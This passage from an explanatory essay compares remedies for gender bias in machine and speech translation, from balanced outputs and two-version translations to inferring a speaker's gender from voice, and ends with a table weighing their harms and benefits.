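A developer could also adjust the output so that women make up a fair share of the engineers and doctors across many translations. This could reduce stereotyping and under-representation, but it would make the translations less accurate about individuals, as random pronouns did in the example of 100 doctors. If those sentences came from job references, more applicants would have a reference that contradicted their CV, though the applicants affected would no longer all be women.

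Kate Crawford raised a different objection to this kind of correction in her 2017 keynote. Google had reworked its image search after queries such as "CEO" returned almost entirely men. Gizmodo reports that Crawford questioned such attempts at "scrubbing to neutral", asking who decides what to remove and "whose idea of neutrality is at work?" If neutral means the world as it is, the correction keeps the results of past discrimination, but if it means an even split, the developer has built a decision about how the world should look into the product.

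Unlike image search results, a translation can be checked against a source text. Google's measure for its two-version feature counts a translation as biased if it adds a gender that the source doesn't specify, so it needs neither employment figures nor a view about how many engineers should be women. When the source doesn't specify a gender, the user can choose between the feminine and masculine versions.

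This answers Crawford's question about proportions, but not the question of who decides which options the user gets. Google lists feminine and masculine translations in alphabetical order of their labels, which puts the feminine first in English. This avoids favouring either gender, but leaving out non-binary forms is still a decision. Fidelity to the source doesn't settle everything either. The two people who judged the Hindi translations could see the English, yet they preferred the ordinary version in 42.3% of cases and the version with preserved gender in 39.3%. Crawford doubted that such questions had a single, easily quantifiable answer, and wanted ethics, anthropology and other disciplines to help with them.

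### Correction from the speaker's voice

A speaker's voice can give translation software evidence of gender that written text lacks. To say "I went" in Hindi, a man uses *gaya* and a woman uses *gayi*, but the English is the same for both. In September 2026, researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology Indore presented HGAST (Hierarchical Gender Arbitration for Speech Translation), which corrects translations from English into Hindi, Marathi and Gujarati. According to Free Press Journal's *IIT Indore Develops AI Tool HGAST To Fix Gender Bias* (2026), the tool detects the speaker's gender from the voice, determines which verb form the sentence needs, has a language model make only verified word substitutions, and checks that the meaning and grammar haven't otherwise changed. It works on the output of existing systems, so developers don't have to retrain them.

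Rediff's *IIT Indore Develops AI Tool To Correct Gender Bias* (2026) reports that the tool's accuracy for female speakers reached 98.88% in Hindi and 100% in Marathi. These figures need to be compared with the accuracy for male speakers, because a tool that used feminine verbs for everyone would also score 100% for women.

Inferring a speaker's gender from her voice reduces both harms for a woman whose voice the tool classifies correctly. Her listeners hear her described as a woman, and she doesn't have to correct anything. It also helps readers and listeners who can't check the source. But her voice gives no evidence of anyone else's gender, so the doctor's gender in "My doctor went home" remains ambiguous.

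In another invented example, 1,000 people use a speech translator, half of them women, and the software infers the wrong gender from the voices of 20. A masculine default misgenders 500 people, and correcting it from the voice reduces that to 20. But the correction will probably misgender the same 20 people every time they speak. They may include a trans man with a high voice, who is worse off because the masculine default had described him correctly.

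Lowering his pitch might not prevent this. Conti and colleagues found that their more accurate speech translation models used first-person pronouns to link gendered words to the speaker, and drew on information from across the frequency spectrum, not mainly pitch. *Different Speech Translation Models* (2025) accepts that people also infer gender from voices but argues that this should not be the default.

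Letting the speaker decide is safer. *Addressing speaker gender bias in large scale speech translation systems* (2025) acknowledges that voice is unsuitable evidence of gender for some people, including transgender people and children, and proposes a system with three modes. "Auto" infers the gender from the voice, while "Masculine" and "Feminine" let the user set it. The system averaged above 90% gender accuracy from English into Spanish and Italian. The trans man could leave it set to "Masculine", but no mode suits a speaker who wants neither form.

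Tests can hide the harm if they also use the speaker's voice to decide which gender is correct. *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a language model to determine the speaker's gender from the audio and to give a low score if the gender in the translation is "wrong or ambiguous". A model that followed this prompt would reward a translation that misgendered the trans man to match his voice, and mark down a gender-neutral one.

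In the table below, an asterisk marks entries that are based on measurements of translations. The other entries are inferences from how the remedies work. The measurements cover the translated text, not users' time, readers' beliefs or anyone's decisions. Allocational harm here includes unequal service.

| Remedy | Representational harm | Allocational harm | Writer or speaker | Reader without the source | Person described |
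|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions | Fewer unsupported defaults* | Less correcting; benefit lost if only one version is passed on | Chooses a version | Knows the gender is open, but has to guess | Has a correct version, unless non-binary |
| Choice for each person | Smaller masculine lean*, which can return in a single text | Less correcting | Sets each gender | Still has to guess | Correct if the user knows the gender |
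| Neutral wording | Avoids a wrong gender, but can hide a stated one* | Fewer false contradictions | May have to add gender | Not misled, but less informed* | Can become less visible* |
| Instruction to preserve gender | No gain in the Hindi test* | No clear gain | Can't tell whether it worked | Stated gender still often missing* | Often still hidden* |
| Added words for "woman" or "man" | Preserves far more stated genders* | Clearer identity, but perhaps more editing | Gets less fluent text* | Can usually see the gender* | Usually visible* |
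| Context from the writer | Can prevent a wrong default | Less correcting | Has to know what to mention | Can rarely supply it | Correct if the writer mentions them |
| Balanced totals | More even portrayal | Spreads errors without removing them | Still has to correct | Still misled about individuals | May get the wrong gender |
| Correction from voice | More correct forms for female speakers* | Less correcting for most speakers | Helped if the voice is a reliable guide | Usually learns the speaker's gender | Helps only the speaker, and can misgender |
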